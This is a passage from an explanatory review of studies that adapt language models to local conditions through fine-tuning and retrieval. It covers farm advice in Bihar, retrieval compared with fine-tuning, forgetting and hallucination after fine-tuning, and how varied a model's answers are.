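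| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 51.1% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 50.3% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 94.2% | 84.3% |

The average expert answer contained about nine facts, so GPT-4o Mini covered between two and three of them before fine-tuning and between four and five after. Some of this gain probably came from stating more facts, since the fine-tuned models gave about 40% more per reply. The drop in precision is hard to interpret, because a fact the experts left out may still be true. In a blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini to the original for 66% of 308 questions, although they could not call a tie.

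The fine-tuned model is clearly better at answering questions from Bihar. But the test questions came from the same state as the training questions and had a similar mix of crops and topics, so the test resembles the La Paz column in the table above. The test can't show whether the model learned facts about Bihar, a default answer that suits Bihar, or how to adapt its advice to the conditions.

The difference would matter to a farmer elsewhere. Singh and colleagues note that advice on rice pests differs between Bihar and western Kenya because the pests and regulations differ, and that other regions would need their own facts from local experts. Digital Green had already reviewed answers from Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so a test on other countries seems feasible.

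Within Bihar, the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini averaged 61% for irrigation on a combined measure of recall and precision, but only 45% for harvest timing and 23% for the harvest timing of vegetables. The researchers attribute the low harvest scores partly to sparse training data and partly to the fact that the right time depends on the variety, the weather and the market. This pattern may mean that the model learned facts without learning how conditions change them, but the evidence is thin because the analysis divided 211 questions among 19 combinations of crop and topic.

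Adding training data sometimes made the advice worse. The researchers supplemented the experts' answers with synthetic ones drawn from documents, video transcripts, web searches and other models.

| Training data for GPT-4o Mini | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| About 12,000 expert-checked examples | 51.8% |
| 42,000 mixed examples | 45.5% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 33.0% |
| 130,000 mixed examples | 52.7% |

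With 62,000 examples, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. Singh and colleagues suspect that the synthetic answers pulled the model away from the experts' style, and that the largest set was big enough to make up for this, but they didn't test either explanation. Training on more than ten times as many examples produced almost no gain over training on the experts' answers alone.

### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

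Singh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that searches documents. *RAG vs Fine-Tuning*, an earlier Microsoft study by Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024), made this comparison for farm advice. It used 573 documents about farming in Washington state and tested models on 273 questions about the same state. GPT-4 graded every answer, first against a list of what the answer should contain and then on whether it was fully correct.

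| GPT-4 set-up | Average score against the list | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 75% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning | 81% | 45% |
| Retrieval | 80% | 60% |
| Both | 86% | 61% |

In the first column, fine-tuning and retrieval look equally useful, and their benefits seem to add up when they are combined. In the second column, retrieval helped far more than fine-tuning, which added only one point when combined with it. Fine-tuning also didn't replace ordinary assistant training. A Llama 2 model tuned directly on the farm data scored 68% against the list, below the general chat version's 76%.

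Balaguer and colleagues wanted to give farmers location-specific advice, but in this comparison they trained and tested the models on one state. In another experiment, which covered all 50 states, they chose 1,000 questions that were similar across at least three states, removed them from the training data, and measured how often GPT-4's answers resembled the reference answers. Fine-tuning raised the figure from 47% to 72%. This shows that the model could apply advice from one state to another where their questions were similar. Testing whether the model adapts its answers to local conditions would require questions for which another state's advice is wrong.

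Their example of generic advice is also weaker than they suggest. They write that GPT-4 gave the same answer about when to plant trees in Arkansas, Connecticut and Georgia. It gave the same months for Arkansas and Georgia, but put spring planting two months later for Connecticut. The expert's answer for Arkansas, which was supposed to be more precise, named only the seasons, spring and fall.

Retrieval became less accurate as the researchers added documents from other states. The passage a question was based on was among the top three results 81.5% of the time when the collection contained only Washington documents, but 75.0% of the time after the additions. This is a good reason to rank local documents first.

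In a 2026 study from the carmaker BMW, *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues tested four models on questions about car manuals and vehicle defects. They tested each model on its own, with fine-tuning, with retrieval and with both. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. The paper also cites a study by Soudani and others in which retrieval's advantage was especially large for less popular Wikipedia articles. This fits the earlier evidence that models recall rare facts poorly.

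Fine-tuning also shortened the answers. GPT-4o's average reply about car manuals fell from 166 tokens to 26. Replies this short are convenient for looking up a fact, but they leave little room to state an assumption or cover a second case.

The BMW questions tested GPT-4o, its smaller version and two Llama 3 models on facts from company documents, not on whether their answers changed with the user's situation. No study yet seems to have directly compared fine-tuning, retrieval and the two combined using current models and questions whose answers depend on the user's conditions. Retrieval did better on factual questions, which is a reason to expect it to supply local facts better, but little evidence about which method is better at making a model apply those facts to the right person.

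### Transfer to places outside the training set

The closest evidence on new conditions comes from work on culture. *Zhyper* (2025) describes a way to adjust a model to a country's norms. The main version identifies each country with a text description, and a variant uses an arbitrary code. Both worked for countries in the training set, but only the text version also worked well for new ones, probably because a new description can resemble something the model has learned, while a new code has no meaning to it. For advice, this suggests including relevant conditions such as soil and rainfall in the training examples, not just the district's name. However, even the text version did less well than competing methods in Oceania, and matching cultural norms is a different task from giving correct advice.

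Developers can also label text by place earlier, during pretraining. *MAPLE* (2026) pretrained models on documents from several continents, each labeled with where it came from. The labels helped the models predict new text from the same region. However, a single model for four continents still predicted each continent's text less well than a model that specialized in that continent. These results measure how well a model predicts local text, which may include local mistakes.

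A model can also sound local without matching local people in other ways. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on posts from Reddit and Yahoo to imitate people in different countries. The models' language became more like people's in every country. But of 25 set-ups, only two fine-tuned ones matched people's preferred topics better than simple prompts did.

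### What fine-tuning can damage

Teaching a model new facts can make it forget old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. They then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
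|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None included | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training | About 91% |

The first two rows show that the new facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. Changing only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, protected the old facts but prevented the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation worked better because it let the model learn new facts while penalizing it when its probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself.

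The model forgot more when the new facts closely resembled ones it already knew. When Kaplan and colleagues taught it that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is worrying for local advice, because facts about rice in Bihar closely resemble facts about rice elsewhere. However, they didn't test advice, and the loss was smaller with a more ordinary set of 15,000 training examples. Accuracy on known facts then fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it had started.

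Fine-tuning on new facts may also make a model attend less to the question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on new facts gave less attention to the key names in a question and relied more on the surrounding text. False answers increased most when an entire type of knowledge in the training set was new. Mixing in some familiar facts late in training largely restored the attention and reduced the errors. If the same happens with conditions, fine-tuning on unfamiliar local facts could make a model more likely to overlook the country or crop that a user has named, but nobody seems to have tested this.

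Even facts that a model learns perfectly can go out of date. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) gives pesticide registration and local policy as examples, and recommends retrieval for such information. Singh and colleagues estimate that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance change within one to three years. They suggest using fine-tuning for stable principles and retrieval for what changes quickly. That division seems sensible, though they haven't tested it.

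### More varied answers are not necessarily better advice

Fine-tuning can also change how varied a model's answers are, which matters because post-training often narrows them to one default. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, this collision probability is:

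C = Σ_a p(a)²

R is the model's C divided by the target's. If R is above 1, the model repeats itself too much, and if it is below 1, the model is too varied.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked how someone in it would answer. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the target on every survey. Smaller training sets could move a model further from the target. One model that had started near it rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. For programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were instead of whether they matched exactly. Two models began too varied and two not varied enough, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

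This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. But the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers, as an invented example shows:

| | Answer A | Answer B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | 0.58 | |
| Model that repeats itself too much | 95% | 5% | 0.905 | 1.56 |
| Model with the answers reversed | 30% | 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The last model has a perfect ratio although it gives the wrong answer the most probability. The researchers prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the target's. A model that closely fits people's answers must therefore have about the right variety, but having the right variety doesn't guarantee a close fit.

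In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to preserve variety by changing pretraining as well as fine-tuning. They add tags to the training text that describe its topic, location and other features. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write responses that fit their tags but is mostly not trained to produce the tags, so it keeps the wide range of tags it learned in pretraining. When it answers, it generates tags first and then a response to match.

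On a story-writing test, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the variety score of a 2.5-billion-parameter model from 8.56 to 6.88. The model trained with tags scored 8.30, a drop about a sixth as large, and the two fine-tuned models did almost equally well on standard benchmarks. In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning stories covered a limited range of topics, and ordinary fine-tuning reproduced that narrowness much more than training with tags did. This supports the idea that a small, uniform set of examples can create a default. Most of the benefit disappeared when pretraining didn't include the tags, so the method can't quickly fix existing assistants.

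For one story, the model generated the location tag "Baghdad", although the prompt had not mentioned a place. A random location is useful in fiction, but a farmer in Bihar needs advice for Bihar. Springer and colleagues recommend tags for choices that the prompt hasn't settled. The model should treat any condition the user states, such as a location, as settled.

Varying answers at random can even increase errors. In the earlier library example, a model that gave each name as often as users had the matching version was wrong more often than one that always gave the old name, and neither considered the version a user had stated.
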